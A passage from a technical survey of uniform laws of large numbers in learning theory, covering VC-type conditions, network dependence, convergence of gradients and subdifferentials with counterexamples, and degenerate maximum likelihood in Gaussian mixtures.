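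A single sample size works for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension v is finite. The required size is of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², as Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026) recall in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*. Banerjee calls families with this property uniform Glivenko–Cantelli classes, and uses them for a dose–response trial in which the number of doses and the number of people per dose both grow. The distribution then changes with the sample size, so a law for one fixed P would not be enough.

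A uniform law can hold for a particular P even when the VC dimension is infinite. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension because they shatter any number of points on a circle. If X is uniform on the circle, the law fails. The convex hull of the sample contains every observation but has probability zero, so its empirical and true probabilities differ by 1. But if X is uniform on a square, the law holds. If we divide the square into m² equal cells, the boundary of a convex set meets at most a fixed multiple of m of them. The cells inside the set form a lower bracket and the cells that touch it form an upper one, and their probabilities differ by at most order 1/m. For each m there are finitely many unions of cells, so the bracketing theorem applies.

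### Dependent data

The basic proof and the bracketing proof use independence only to get a strong law for finitely many functions of one observation, so any other condition that gives such a law is enough. In a stationary time series, the joint distribution of the observations does not change over time. If the series is also ergodic, the average of any function with finite expectation converges to that expectation, and both proofs work unchanged. The single draw repeated forever is stationary but not ergodic.

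Data from a network have no time order, so they need a different condition. Sasaki (2025), in *Uniform Limit Theory for Network Data*, takes one from work by Denis Kojevnikov, Vadim Marmer and Kyungchul Song. Each of n nodes has an observation, and the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Given the network and any shocks common to all nodes, a coefficient ϑ_n(s) limits the covariance between groups of nodes at distance s or more. Let D_n(s) be the average number of nodes at distance exactly s from a node. The condition is that

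(1/n) Σ over s ≥ 1 of D_n(s) ϑ_n(s) → 0

On a long chain, each node has at most two others at any given distance, so the condition holds if the coefficients have a bounded sum. If every node is linked to every other, all the others are at distance 1, and the condition holds only if ϑ_n(1) tends to zero.

Sasaki also assumes that Θ is compact, that each loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the observation, and that the loss is Lipschitz in θ with a constant that does not depend on the observation. Covering Θ with a finite net then extends the pointwise law to a uniform one, so the empirical risk converges almost surely, uniformly over Θ, to the average conditional expectation of the loss given the common shocks.

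For estimation one usually wants the unconditional expectation. Sasaki states a corollary for it that assumes faster decay of the coefficients and a sparse network, and derives the consistency of estimators from it. These extra conditions are not enough. In one counterexample, a single fair coin toss, which is a common shock, gives every node the same observation, 0 or 1. Given the toss, the observations are constant and all their covariances are zero, so the conditions on dependence hold on any sufficiently sparse network. But under a squared loss (clipped to keep it bounded), the empirical minimiser is 0 or 1 for every n, while the unconditional risk is lowest at 1/2. The corollary also needs the difference between the conditional and unconditional risks to tend to zero as n grows. If the network is fixed and there are no common shocks, the two risks are equal and Sasaki's main theorem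 already gives the result.

### Estimators other than the sample average

When the sample average does not satisfy a uniform law, another estimate of the risk may. Minimising that estimate would give the same bound on the excess risk, with the estimate's largest error in place of Δ_n. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025) propose this as an alternative to ERM in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*.

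Each observation is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that records which events in a countable list occurred, such as the errors of a countable list of classifiers. The distribution belongs to a known collection Q, and its mean vector lists the probabilities of all the events. Q permits uniform mean estimation if some estimator of this vector has an expected largest error over all the events that tends to zero as the sample grows, under every distribution in Q.

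Suppose the events are independent and each has probability 1/2. For any n, infinitely many of them occur in all n observations, so the largest error of the sample average is 1/2. But if Q contains only this distribution, an estimator that always answers 1/2 makes no error.

Devale and colleagues prove that uniform mean estimation is possible whenever the mean vectors are separable. This means that for every ε, some countable list of vectors comes within ε of every mean vector in all coordinates at once. The estimator goes down the list and returns the first candidate that differs from the sample average by less than

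ε + √(3 ln n / n)

at each of the first n coordinates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average is reliable on those coordinates. Only finitely many candidates come before the first good one, and each of them is wrong by more than ε at some coordinate, so enough data eliminates them all. Repeating this for smaller and smaller ε gives convergence.

Separability is not necessary, however. If every event has probability 0 or 1, a single observation determines the whole mean vector, although uncountably many such vectors lie at distance 1 from each other. In a less trivial example, independent events are indexed by the nodes of an infinite binary tree and have probability 2/3 along one infinite branch and 1/3 everywhere else. Averaging along whole branches identifies that branch almost surely from 36 observations. If the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 can instead occur in any arrangement, no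 estimator works, because it must judge each event's probability from n observations of that event alone.

The same paper proves that a countable union of collections that permit uniform mean estimation also permits it, which settles a 2025 conjecture by Doron Cohen, Aryeh Kontorovich and Roi Weiss. No necessary and sufficient condition is known yet. The main theorem gives no rate, and the required sample size may differ between distributions in Q.

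Holzman and colleagues require a single sample size that works for every distribution in a family, so they restrict the dependence between coordinates. Let each observation have d coordinates, and compare its distribution P with the distribution P' that has the same marginals but independent coordinates. The family is uniformly box-continuous if for every α > 0 there is a β > 0 such that, for every P in the family, any event with probability at least α under P has probability at least β under P'. Product distributions satisfy this condition with β = α. Pairs of normal variables satisfy it with a smaller β if their correlations are bounded away from 1 and −1. The uniform distribution on a circle does not satisfy it, because the circle has probability zero under P'.

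The corresponding dimension, the linear VC dimension, is the size of the largest shattered set whose points agree in all but one coordinate. A convex set meets any line in an interval, so the class of convex sets has linear VC dimension 2, although its VC dimension is infinite in two or more dimensions. By the main theorem, the linear VC dimension is finite if and only if, for every uniformly box-continuous family, some estimator gets all the probabilities right to within ε using a single sample size for the whole family.

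The sample average need not be that estimator. In a grid with a million rows and a million columns, consider the sets that contain exactly one cell from each row and column. The linear VC dimension of these sets is only 1. If 100 cells are drawn uniformly at random, then with probability at least 99% no two share a row or column. Some set then contains all 100, so its observed frequency is 1, although its probability is one in a million.

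Holzman and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the sample. They take the coordinate values that occur in the first part and form the grid of all their combinations. They then group events that contain the same grid points and choose one representative from each group. They use the second part of the sample to estimate each representative's probability, and assign that estimate to every event in the group. There are only finitely many representatives, and with enough data, events in the same group have almost the same probability under P.

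For product distributions with linear VC dimension g, a sample of order

(d²/ε²) [g + ln(1/δ)]

is enough. For general box-continuous families, the upper bound grows faster than exponentially in d, while the lower bound does not involve d at all. Some dependence on d is unavoidable for certain families: with d independent binary coordinates and all possible events, at least order d/ε observations are necessary. With infinitely many coordinates, a finite linear VC dimension is therefore no longer sufficient. A finite VC dimension is not necessary either, since some families of infinite dimension contain only events about long-run averages, which have probability 0 or 1 under every product distribution, and one observation settles them all.

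## Do the gradients converge uniformly too?

A uniform law compares the values of the empirical risk R_n with those of the risk R. But gradient descent and most other methods of minimising R_n follow its gradient and stop where the gradient is nearly zero. A learner using such a method needs to know whether the gradient of R is also nearly zero there.

Uniform convergence of functions does not guarantee uniform convergence of their gradients. The function sin(kθ)/k never exceeds 1/k in absolute value, so it converges uniformly to zero as k grows, but its derivative, cos(kθ), oscillates between −1 and 1 for every k. Adding θ/2 to each function gives the limit θ/2, which has slope 1/2 everywhere. Yet θ/2 + sin(kθ)/k has a local minimum in every interval of length 2π/k, and an algorithm that goes downhill in small steps gets stuck in the first one it reaches.

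### Applying the theorem to the gradient

Write ∇l(θ, x) for the gradient of the loss in θ, which is the vector of its d partial derivatives, and define the gradient gap as

Γ_n = sup over θ in Θ of ‖∇R_n(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖

Let Θ be compact, and suppose that on some open set containing Θ the risk is finite and

- l(θ, x) is continuously differentiable in θ for every x;
- ‖∇l(θ, x)‖ ≤ G(x) for every θ, where E G(X) < ∞.

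Then R is continuously differentiable, its gradient is E ∇l(θ, X), and Γ_n tends to zero almost surely.

This follows from applying the basic theorem d times, once with each partial derivative as the loss. Each partial derivative is continuous in θ by assumption and measurable in x because it is a limit of difference quotients, and G is an envelope for it. The length of a vector is at most the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, so the d uniform laws together give uniform convergence of ∇R_n to E ∇l(θ, X).

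It remains to check that this limit is the gradient of R. Let e_j be the unit vector in direction j. By the mean value theorem, the quotient

[l(θ + t e_j, x) − l(θ, x)] / t

equals the j-th partial derivative at some point between θ and θ + t e_j, so it is at most G(x) in absolute value. Dominated convergence then allows us to let t go to zero inside the expectation.

For squared loss the derivative is 2(θ − x), and the gap between the derivatives of R_n and R is 2|X̄ − μ| at every θ. The derivatives therefore converge uniformly on the whole real line, even though the gap between R_n and R themselves is unbounded there.

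A loss can have an envelope even if its gradient does not. Suppose X exceeds s with probability 1/s for every s ≥ 1, and let the loss be sin(x²θ)/x for θ in [−1, 1]. The absolute value of this loss never exceeds 1, so the uniform law holds for the loss. But its derivative at θ = 0 is x, so the slope of R_n at 0 is the sample mean of X, which grows without limit as n increases because X has infinite expectation. The risk has a vertical tangent at 0. The gradient of the Gaussian loss also has no envelope if the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

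### Flat points of the empirical risk

By the triangle inequality, every θ in Θ satisfies

‖∇R(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∇R_n(θ)‖ + Γ_n

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, call the first term on the right the optimisation error and the gap at θ the generalisation error. Once the empirical gradient is much smaller than Γ_n, further steps can hardly improve the bound, which suggests stopping at that point.

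If the risk's gradient has length at least c throughout some region, R_n has no stationary point there as soon as Γ_n < c. On a compact Θ it follows that all stationary points of R_n approach the set of stationary points of R, by the same reasoning as in the argmin theorem. (A minimiser on the boundary of Θ need not be stationary.)

As with minimisers, the converse can fail. Let the loss be θ³ + xθ on [−1, 1], where X has mean zero. The risk θ³ has one stationary point, at 0. The derivative of the empirical risk R_n is 3θ² + X̄, so R_n has no stationary point if X̄ is positive and two if X̄ is slightly negative. This happens because the second derivative of the risk is zero at the stationary point, so adding a small linear term can remove the point or split it in two.

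The earlier loss (θ² − 1)² + xθ behaves better. Its risk has stationary points at −1, 0 and 1, where the second derivative is 8, −4 and 8. With X̄ = 0.1, the empirical risk has stationary points at about −1.012, 0.025 and 0.987, and the first and last are still local minima.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, turned this observation into a theorem with sample sizes. They take Θ to be a ball of radius r in d dimensions and assume that the gradient of the loss has tails as light as a normal variable's, that its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has exponentially light tails, and that the Hessian is Lipschitz in θ with an integrable constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

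Γ_n ≤ τ √(C d ln n / n)

once n is at least C d ln d. Here τ measures the noise in the gradient, and C depends only logarithmically on r and δ. A bound of the same order holds for the Hessians.

Next they assume that the risk is strongly Morse, meaning that the norm of its gradient exceeds some ε > 0 on the boundary of the ball, and that wherever the norm is at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some η > 0 in absolute value. The risk θ³, for example, fails this condition for every ε and η. If the condition holds and there is enough data, the stationary points of R_n and R correspond one to one, with minima matched to minima and saddles to saddles, and the two points in each pair lie within (2τ/η)√(C d ln n / n) of each other.

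Mei and colleagues apply their results to classification with the loss (y − σ(⟨θ, x⟩))², where σ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. This loss isn't convex in θ. If the model is correct and the inputs are light-tailed and vary in every direction, they show that R_n has a single local minimiser once n is of order d ln d. Gradient descent reaches it at a geometric rate that doesn't depend on n or d. For an equal mixture of two normal distributions with known covariance, the empirical risk has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the components.

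### Gradient domination

A small risk gradient is not yet a small risk, since the point may be a saddle or a poor local minimum. Gradient domination rules this out. It requires constants c > 0 and α between 1 and 2 such that

R(θ) − R* ≤ c ‖∇R(θ)‖^α for every θ in Θ

Every stationary point of the risk is then a global minimiser. The case α = 2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Combined with the triangle inequality above, gradient domination gives

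R(θ̂_n) − R* ≤ c (‖∇R_n(θ̂_n)‖ + Γ_n)^α

This bound holds even if θ̂_n minimises neither the risk nor the empirical risk. It requires gradient domination only for the risk, and the empirical risk may well violate that condition.

For the mean, R(θ) − R* = (θ − μ)² and the derivative is 2(θ − μ), so the condition holds with α = 2 and c = 1/4. In the earlier example with 10,000 observations, the bound from function values was 0.068 and the actual excess risk was 0.0001. The gradient gap is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the new bound is 0.02²/4 = 0.0001, which equals the actual excess risk. Differentiating removes the error A_n because it is the same for every θ.

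Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, built their analysis on this condition and verified it for the classification loss above, among others. The argument for α = 1 is short. Suppose that E[Y | X] = σ(⟨θ*, X⟩), that θ and θ* have length at most B, and that the slope of σ lies between m > 0 and M on the relevant range. Write a = ⟨θ, X⟩ and b = ⟨θ*, X⟩. Then

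R(θ) − R* = E (σ(a) − σ(b))²

⟨∇R(θ), θ − θ*⟩ = 2 E [(σ(a) − σ(b)) (a − b) σ′(a)]

Since σ is increasing with slope at most M, the product (σ(a) − σ(b))(a − b) is at least (σ(a) − σ(b))²/M. The second line is therefore at least 2m/M times the first. It is also at most 2B‖∇R(θ)‖, and so

R(θ) − R* ≤ (MB/m) ‖∇R(θ)‖

The argument depends on the model being correct, because otherwise the first line fails.

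A similar calculation gives α = 2, but with a constant proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of E XXᵀ. If the gradient gap is of order 1/√n, the excess risk is of order 1/√n when α = 1 and of order 1/(λn) when α = 2. If the inputs have length at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so λ is at most 1/d. Ignoring other constants, the second rate is therefore better only when n exceeds d².

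The first rate is useful in high dimensions only if we can bound Γ_n by something that does not grow with d. The net argument gives √(d/n). Foster and colleagues instead use the fact that if a loss depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩, its gradient is a number times x. They bound the Rademacher complexity of these numbers and, separately, the length of the sum of the inputs after each is multiplied by a random sign. In Euclidean space the expected length of that sum is at most √n times the largest input's length, whatever the dimension. For a single ReLU, the function max(0, ⟨θ, x⟩), which is not smooth, they show that the gradients have no dimension-free rate in the worst case, although a margin assumption on the data restores one.

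Later work sharpened these bounds. *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) restricts the supremum to a neighbourhood and compares the resulting rates under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with the global ones. In *Generalization Guarantees of Randomized Block Coordinate Descent for Nonconvex Learning* (2026), the leading term is √(V_n d/n) up to logarithms, where V_n is the average squared length of the gradients on the sample and replaces the largest possible length. The remaining term is of order d/n. V_n is small at a parameter that fits nearly every observation, so the bound there is close to d/n.

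One can also avoid the supremum over Θ by bounding the gap only at the algorithm's output. According to *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), Lei introduced a notion of gradient stability in 2023 that bounds this gap by a multiple of ε + n^(−1/2), where ε measures how much the gradients can change when one observation is replaced. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) obtains gradient bounds from this kind of stability without assuming a smooth loss or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

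### Losses with kinks

The absolute loss |x − θ| has no derivative at θ = x. For a convex function f, the usual substitute is the subdifferential ∂f(θ), the set of all vectors v such that

f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨v, θ′ − θ⟩ for every θ′

In one dimension, the subdifferential ∂f(θ) of a convex function f is the set of slopes of the lines that touch the graph at θ and never rise above it. For f(θ) = |θ|, it is {−1} to the left of zero, {1} to the right, and the whole interval [−1, 1] at zero. For a Lipschitz function that is not convex, the Clarke subdifferential consists of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching θ, together with all weighted averages of those limits. In both cases, θ is stationary if ∂f(θ) contains 0.

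Subdifferentials are sets, so we measure how far apart they are by the Hausdorff distance, as we did for sets of minimisers. For two closed intervals, this is the larger of the distance between their left endpoints and the distance between their right endpoints.

For the absolute loss, the right endpoint of ∂R_n(θ) is twice the share of observations at or below θ, minus 1, and the left endpoint is twice the share strictly below θ, minus 1. Both shares converge uniformly over the whole line by the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, so the subdifferentials do too.

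The uniform law for subdifferentials holds if the loss has an integrable Lipschitz constant and is differentiable with probability one at each fixed θ. But these conditions make R continuously differentiable, so they exclude every risk with a kink. Alexander Shapiro and Huifu Xu asked in 2007 whether the law holds more generally. *Failure of uniform laws of large numbers for subdifferentials and beyond* (Tian and Royset, 2026) showed that it does not.

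Their positive result is for convex losses of a single real parameter. If the Lipschitz constants have a finite expectation, the subdifferentials converge uniformly on the whole real line, even where the risk has kinks. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so one can choose finitely many cut points between which the expected slope rises by at most ε. For θ between two neighbouring cut points, the slope of each loss lies between its slope just after the left cut point and its slope just before the right one. These two slopes form an ε-bracket, so uniform convergence follows from the bracketing theorem.

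Without convexity, the gradients can fail to converge uniformly even in one dimension. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], so that its binary digits b_1(X), b_2(X), ... are independent fair coin tosses. For each k ≥ 1, let I_k be the interval of radius 1/(4k²) around θ = 1/k. These intervals do not overlap. Let the loss be 0 at θ = 0, with slope b_k(x) in θ on I_k and slope 0 between the intervals. This loss is 1-Lipschitz in θ on [0, 1], so its values obey the uniform law.

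The risk has slope 1/2 on each I_k. As with the infinite list of independent events in the previous section, almost surely some k has b_k = 1 in all n observations. The empirical risk has slope 1 on that I_k, so the largest gap between the slopes is at least 1/2 for every n.

The loss is smooth around 1/k, so the choice of subdifferential makes no difference. The failure is caused by kinks accumulating near 0. The intervals involved are also very small. With ten observations, one expects to search 2^10 (about a thousand) values of k, and I_k is then about 5 × 10^(−7) wide. With twenty observations, it is about a million times narrower.

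A local minimiser can still end up in one of these intervals. If we subtract θ from the loss, the slopes become −1 and 0. The empirical risk is then flat on the interval where all n digits are 1, so every interior point is a local minimiser. Tian and Royset choose such intervals with k ≥ n, so the local minimisers converge to 0 as n grows. But the risk falls at a rate of at least 1/2 on both sides of 0, so 0 is not even a stationary point. ERM is unaffected, since the values still converge.

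### The oscillating active set

Convexity prevents this construction in one dimension because a slope that has risen cannot fall again. In two dimensions, the slope in one direction can go up and down as the parameter moves in the other. Tian and Royset use this freedom. Write θ = (θ_1, θ_2) and let

g(θ, x) = θ_1 + w(θ_2, x)

l(θ, x) = max(g(θ, x), 0) + 35‖θ‖²

The function w is smooth. Near θ_2 = 1/k it has a bump of height 1/(64k⁴), which points up if b_k(x) = 1 and down if b_k(x) = 0. The bumps flatten quickly enough as k grows that the gradient of g is 70-Lipschitz. Adding 35‖θ‖² then makes both pieces of the loss convex, so their maximum is convex too.

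The first piece is active (it determines the maximum) where g is positive. At the point (0, 1/k), if b_k(x) = 1, then g is slightly positive, so the first piece is active and max(g, 0) has slope 1 in direction θ_1. If b_k(x) = 0, then g is slightly negative and the slope is 0. The bump therefore changes the slope by 1, even though it is far too small to matter for the value of the loss. As θ_2 approaches 0 along the line θ_1 = 0, the first piece switches on and off infinitely often, in a pattern that depends on x.

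As before, some k has b_k = 1 for all n observations, so at (0, 1/k) the empirical gradient differs from the risk's gradient by 1/2 in direction θ_1. The function g is smooth, and its gradients obey the uniform law on every compact set, as do those of the constant 0, but the law fails for the gradients of their maximum. The same construction works for median regression with a non-linear model, where the loss is |y − ψ(x, θ)|.

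*Finding a stationary point of a stochastic convex problem* (2026) goes further and gives a convex 1-Lipschitz loss for which an exact empirical minimiser has a large risk gradient at every sample size. Take infinitely many unit vectors u_1, u_2, ... such that for each j the inner products ⟨u_i, u_j⟩ with all the others stay below some s_j < 1. Each observation is a sequence of independent zeros and ones z_1, z_2, ..., with ones of probability 1 − δ, and the loss is

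sup over j of z_j max(⟨θ, u_j⟩ − 1, 0)

Almost surely, some j has z_j = 0 in all n observations. At a point slightly beyond u_j on the ray from the origin, every other term is still zero, so the empirical risk is zero, its lowest possible value, and its gradient is also zero. But the risk's gradient there is (1 − δ)u_j, which has length 1 − δ.

The excess risk of this point is still small. It equals 1 − δ times the distance beyond u_j, and that distance must shrink as n grows because infinitely many unit vectors cannot stay far apart. So for a convex loss with kinks, the risk can be nearly optimal at a point where its gradient is large.

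### Comparing nearby points

For the function |θ|, the gradient at a single point is a poor measure of how close that point is to optimal. The slope is 1 at both θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.000001, although both points are almost optimal. A fairer comparison also considers gradients at nearby parameter values.

Shapiro and Xu proved one such result for Lipschitz losses. For any fixed radius r > 0, the average of the n subdifferentials at θ comes uniformly close to the union of the expected subdifferentials at all parameters within r of θ. The same holds with the average and expected subdifferentials exchanged. The one-dimensional counterexample is consistent with this result. Every loss in it almost surely has subdifferential [0, 1] at θ = 0, so the expected subdifferential there contains the slope 1, even though the risk's subdifferential is only [0, 1/2]. For convex losses, the expected subdifferential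 always equals the subdifferential of the risk. Tian and Royset show that r cannot shrink too fast with n. In their one-dimensional example, the gap of 1/2 persists if r is at most 1/(8K²), where K is about 2^(n+1) ln(n + 1). Their two-dimensional example has a similar threshold.

Graphical convergence compares the whole set of pairs (θ, v) with v in ∂R_n(θ) to the corresponding set for R. A simple example by Ruan (2024), in *Subgradient Selection Convergence Implies Uniform Subdifferential Set Convergence*, shows the difference. Compare |θ| with

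½|θ − 1/n| + ½|θ + 1/n|

The second function is flat between −1/n and 1/n. At θ = 0 the subdifferentials are [−1, 1] and {0}, which are a distance 1 apart for every n. But the graphs of the subdifferentials are only 1/n apart, because any slope that one function has at a point, the other has at some point within 1/n of it. Similarly, in the two-dimensional counterexample, raising θ_1 by slightly more than 1/(64k⁴) gives the risk the missing slope of 1.

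Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove graphical convergence, with rates, for weakly convex losses, which become convex after adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² for some ρ. This class includes all convex functions and all functions with a ρ-Lipschitz gradient. Their tool is the Moreau envelope (unrelated to the envelope F of the uniform law):

R_λ(θ) = min over y of [R(y) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2λ)]

For λ < 1/ρ the Moreau envelope is smooth, and its gradient at θ is (θ − y)/λ, where y is the minimiser. This vector is also a subgradient of R at y. So if the envelope's gradient at θ has length g, R has a subgradient of length g at y, which is a distance λg from θ. For R(θ) = |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope's gradient at θ = 0.01 is 0.01, while the gradient of R there is 1.

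With λ = 1/(2ρ), Davis and Drusvyatskiy bound the largest difference between the gradients of the empirical and true Moreau envelopes by order √(d/n), up to logarithms. They also prove a deterministic bound. If two weakly convex functions differ by at most δ everywhere, the graphs of their subdifferentials are within order √δ of each other. The function δ sin(θ/√δ) shows that this is the right order, since its slope reaches √δ. The bound does not make the gradients of the functions sin(kθ)/k at the start converge, because the ρ they need grows with k. For losses that depend on θ through ⟨θ, x⟩, where the values converge at rate n^(−1/2) in any dimension, the bound gives a dimension-free rate of n^(−1/4) for the graphs. Davis and Drusvyatskiy left open whether n^(−1/2) is possible.

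The stronger, point-by-point law sometimes holds even for a risk with kinks. Ruan first reduces the problem from comparing sets to comparing single vectors. Suppose two functions are weakly convex on an open set, and any one subgradient of each is chosen at every point. The largest distance between the chosen subgradients then bounds the largest Hausdorff distance between the subdifferentials. This works because the functions are differentiable almost everywhere, so the gradient is the only subgradient at those points, and these gradients determine the subdifferentials everywhere else.

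Ruan applies this to losses of the form h(c(θ, x)), where h is a convex function of one variable and c is smooth in θ. If the gradients of c have light enough tails, the subdifferentials converge uniformly on a ball at rate √(max(d, v)/n), up to logarithmic factors, where v is the VC dimension of the sets {x : c(θ, x) ≥ t}. When c is a polynomial in θ of degree at most K, v is at most of order d ln(Kd). An example is robust phase retrieval, which recovers a signal θ from measurements b of ⟨a, θ⟩² using the loss |⟨a, θ⟩² − b|.

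Apart from the fixed term 35‖θ‖², the two-dimensional counterexample has the same form, with h(t) = max(t, 0) and c = g. At θ = (0, 1/k) and t = 0, the set {x : g(θ, x) ≥ t} contains exactly the x whose k-th digit is 1. For every n, these sets shatter some n points, so v is infinite. We therefore cannot simply drop the assumption of finite VC dimension from Ruan's theorem, even if we give up the rate.

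## What goes wrong with Gaussian log-likelihoods, and what repairs it?

If the standard deviation of a Gaussian can be arbitrarily small, neither its log-likelihood nor the gradient has an envelope. That does not mean the uniform law fails for every Gaussian loss. The outcome depends on which parameters the learner fits and on the tails of the data, and maximum likelihood can be consistent even where the law fails. For a normal density with mean m and standard deviation σ, the loss is

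l(m, σ, x) = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + (x − m)²/(2σ²)

The data themselves need not be normal. As before, μ is their true mean.

### Known variance

Fix σ at 1 and let m range over [−B, B]. The loss is then half the squared loss plus a constant. It is unbounded in x, but the basic theorem applies if X has a finite second moment, and the uniform gap is half the one for squared loss:

Δ_n = |A_n|/2 + B|X̄ − μ|

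where A_n is again the error in the second moment. In the earlier example with 10,000 standard normal observations and B = 1, the gap is therefore about 0.017.

If m can be any real number, Δ_n is infinite unless X̄ = μ. ERM still returns the sample mean and is consistent, and the derivatives converge uniformly, just as for squared loss. Consistency also follows from the uniform law on the interval [μ − 1, μ + 1]. The risk at its endpoints is ½ above the minimum, so once the gap on the interval is below ¼, the empirical risk is higher at both endpoints than at μ. Since R_n is convex, its minimiser then lies inside the interval.

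Now suppose that X exceeds s with probability s^(−3/2) for every s ≥ 1. Its mean is 3, but its second moment is infinite, so R(m) is infinite for every m and there is no finite lowest risk to approach. The empirical risk is finite on every sample, and its minimiser X̄ tends to 3. Only the term x²/2 causes trouble, and it is the same for every m. Subtracting the loss at m = 0 removes it:

l(m, x) − l(0, x) = m²/2 − mx

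On [−B, B] this difference has the envelope B²/2 + B|x|, which is integrable as long as X has a finite first moment. Its uniform gap is B|X̄ − μ|. As with the absolute loss, the subtraction does not affect which parameter ERM chooses. The excess risk can also be defined again, as the expectation of l(m, X) − l(μ, X), which is (m − μ)²/2. Subtracting a baseline tightens the bound even when the second moment is finite, reducing the gap from 0.017 to 0.01 in the example with 10,000 observations.

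A baseline does not help if the first moment is also missing. For Cauchy data, the sample mean does not converge, because the average of n observations has the same distribution as a single one. A baseline also does not remove the x² term when σ is free, because the coefficient of x², 1/(2σ²), then differs between parameters.

### One Gaussian with unknown variance

With both m and σ free, the empirical risk is

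R_n(m, σ) = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + [s_n² + (X̄ − m)²]/(2σ²)

If the sample contains at least two distinct values, s_n is positive and the unique minimiser is m = X̄, σ = s_n. By the ordinary law of large numbers, these tend to the true mean and the true standard deviation σ_0, provided the latter is finite and positive. So ERM is consistent. But at m = μ,

R_n(μ, σ) − R(μ, σ) = [average of (X_i − μ)² − σ_0²]/(2σ²)

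and this grows without limit in absolute value as σ approaches zero, unless the numerator happens to be zero. For continuous data, Δ_n is therefore almost surely infinite for every n.

The large gaps do no harm because they occur where the empirical risk is itself very high. A single Gaussian that fits one point closely has a large loss on the others. If the observations are 0 and 1, and a density with σ = 0.01 is centred on 0, the term ln σ lowers the average loss by 4.6, but the distance to the second observation raises it by 2,500.

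With only one observation, or several identical ones, the mean can equal every observation. The squared-error term then vanishes, and the empirical risk tends to minus infinity as σ shrinks to zero. This complicates proofs that treat observations one at a time. Lember, Kangro and Kuljus (2025) point out in *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models* that even for one Gaussian, Wald's proof needs an extra device from Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, which groups observations.

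### A mixture with a collapsing component

In 1894 Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the ratio of forehead width to body length in 1,000 crabs from Naples, since the skewness of the data suggested two species. Pearson matched moments. Statisticians today would use maximum likelihood, and Chen (2016), in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*, warns that they often assume its consistency in error. Chen's counterexample gives equal weight to N(0, 1) and a second normal component with free mean and variance:

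f(x) = ½ φ(x) + (1/(2σ)) φ((x − m)/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. Put m on the first observation, X_1. At that point the second component alone contributes 1/(2σ√(2π)). At every other observation the first component contributes at least φ(X_i)/2, whatever σ is. So

loss at X_1 ≤ ln 2 + ½ ln(2π) + ln σ

loss at X_i ≤ ln 2 + ½ ln(2π) + X_i²/2 for i ≥ 2

and averaging gives

R_n(X_1, σ) ≤ ln 2 + ½ ln(2π) + (ln σ)/n + (1/(2n)) Σ over i ≥ 2 of X_i²

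Only the term (ln σ)/n in this bound depends on σ. It tends to minus infinity as σ approaches zero, so the empirical risk has no minimum for any n. Dividing σ by e^n lowers the bound by one.

The collapse is possible because the standard normal component keeps the negative log-likelihood of every other observation at most ln 2 above its value under the standard normal density alone, so the second component can concentrate on X_1. As σ shrinks to 0 with the sample fixed, the fitted density tends to φ/2 everywhere except at X_1. If the data are standard normal, which the model allows with m = 0 and σ = 1, the excess risk of these fits tends to ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is.

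The learner picks m after seeing X_1, so it can set m = X_1 even though X_1 has probability zero of equalling any m fixed in advance. Dismissing the problem because of that zero probability, as Chen says some people do, repeats Khurgin's mistake.

With standard normal data and the weights fixed at one half, the bound guarantees that the spike beats the true density once σ is below 2^(−n), which is about 8 × 10^(−31) for n = 100. If the learner also fits the weights, a much wider spike is enough. When the spike has weight 1/n and N(0, 1) has the rest, the reduced weight of N(0, 1) raises the total loss on the other observations by at most 1, while the loss at X_1 changes by at most ln(nσ) − X_1²/2. The spike therefore beats the true density once σ is below 1/(en), which is about 0.0037 for n = 100.

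In more than one dimension, the likelihood of a Gaussian mixture can become unbounded without any component shrinking to a point. Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari (2016), in *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling*, explain that one vanishing eigenvalue of a component's covariance matrix is enough, if the component's mean lines up with an observation in that direction. In the plane, for instance, a component can flatten onto a line through two observations. Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari, in *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture*, drew 100 points from ten Gaussians arranged in a circle, and maximum likelihood produced needle-like components. They note that such failures become more common as the dimension grows and less common as the sample grows.

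### Restricting the variances

The simplest repair is a floor, σ ≥ c for some c > 0. If the means and standard deviations are also bounded above, the basic theorem applies. The true parameter has to satisfy the constraint, as *Strong consistency of MLE for finite uniform mixtures* notes for a similar model built from uniform distributions. Otherwise ERM converges to the best permitted approximation. If a single normal distribution has standard deviation 0.05 and the floor is 0.1, the fitted density has an excess loss of

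ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 ≈ 0.32

per observation, relative to the true density. The floor also depends on the units of measurement, so two analysts who use the same number for lengths in metres and in millimetres get different fits. Chen and Tan (2008), in *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, add that with a fixed floor the estimate does not depend continuously on the data.

Another option is to give all k components a common, unknown σ. No floor is then necessary, because a narrow spike forces every other component to be narrow too. Suppose the data have a continuous distribution. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, there is a distance h such that for all large n, no choice of k centres has more than half the observations within h of a centre. The remaining observations each lose at least h²/(2σ²) from their distance, so whatever the means and weights,

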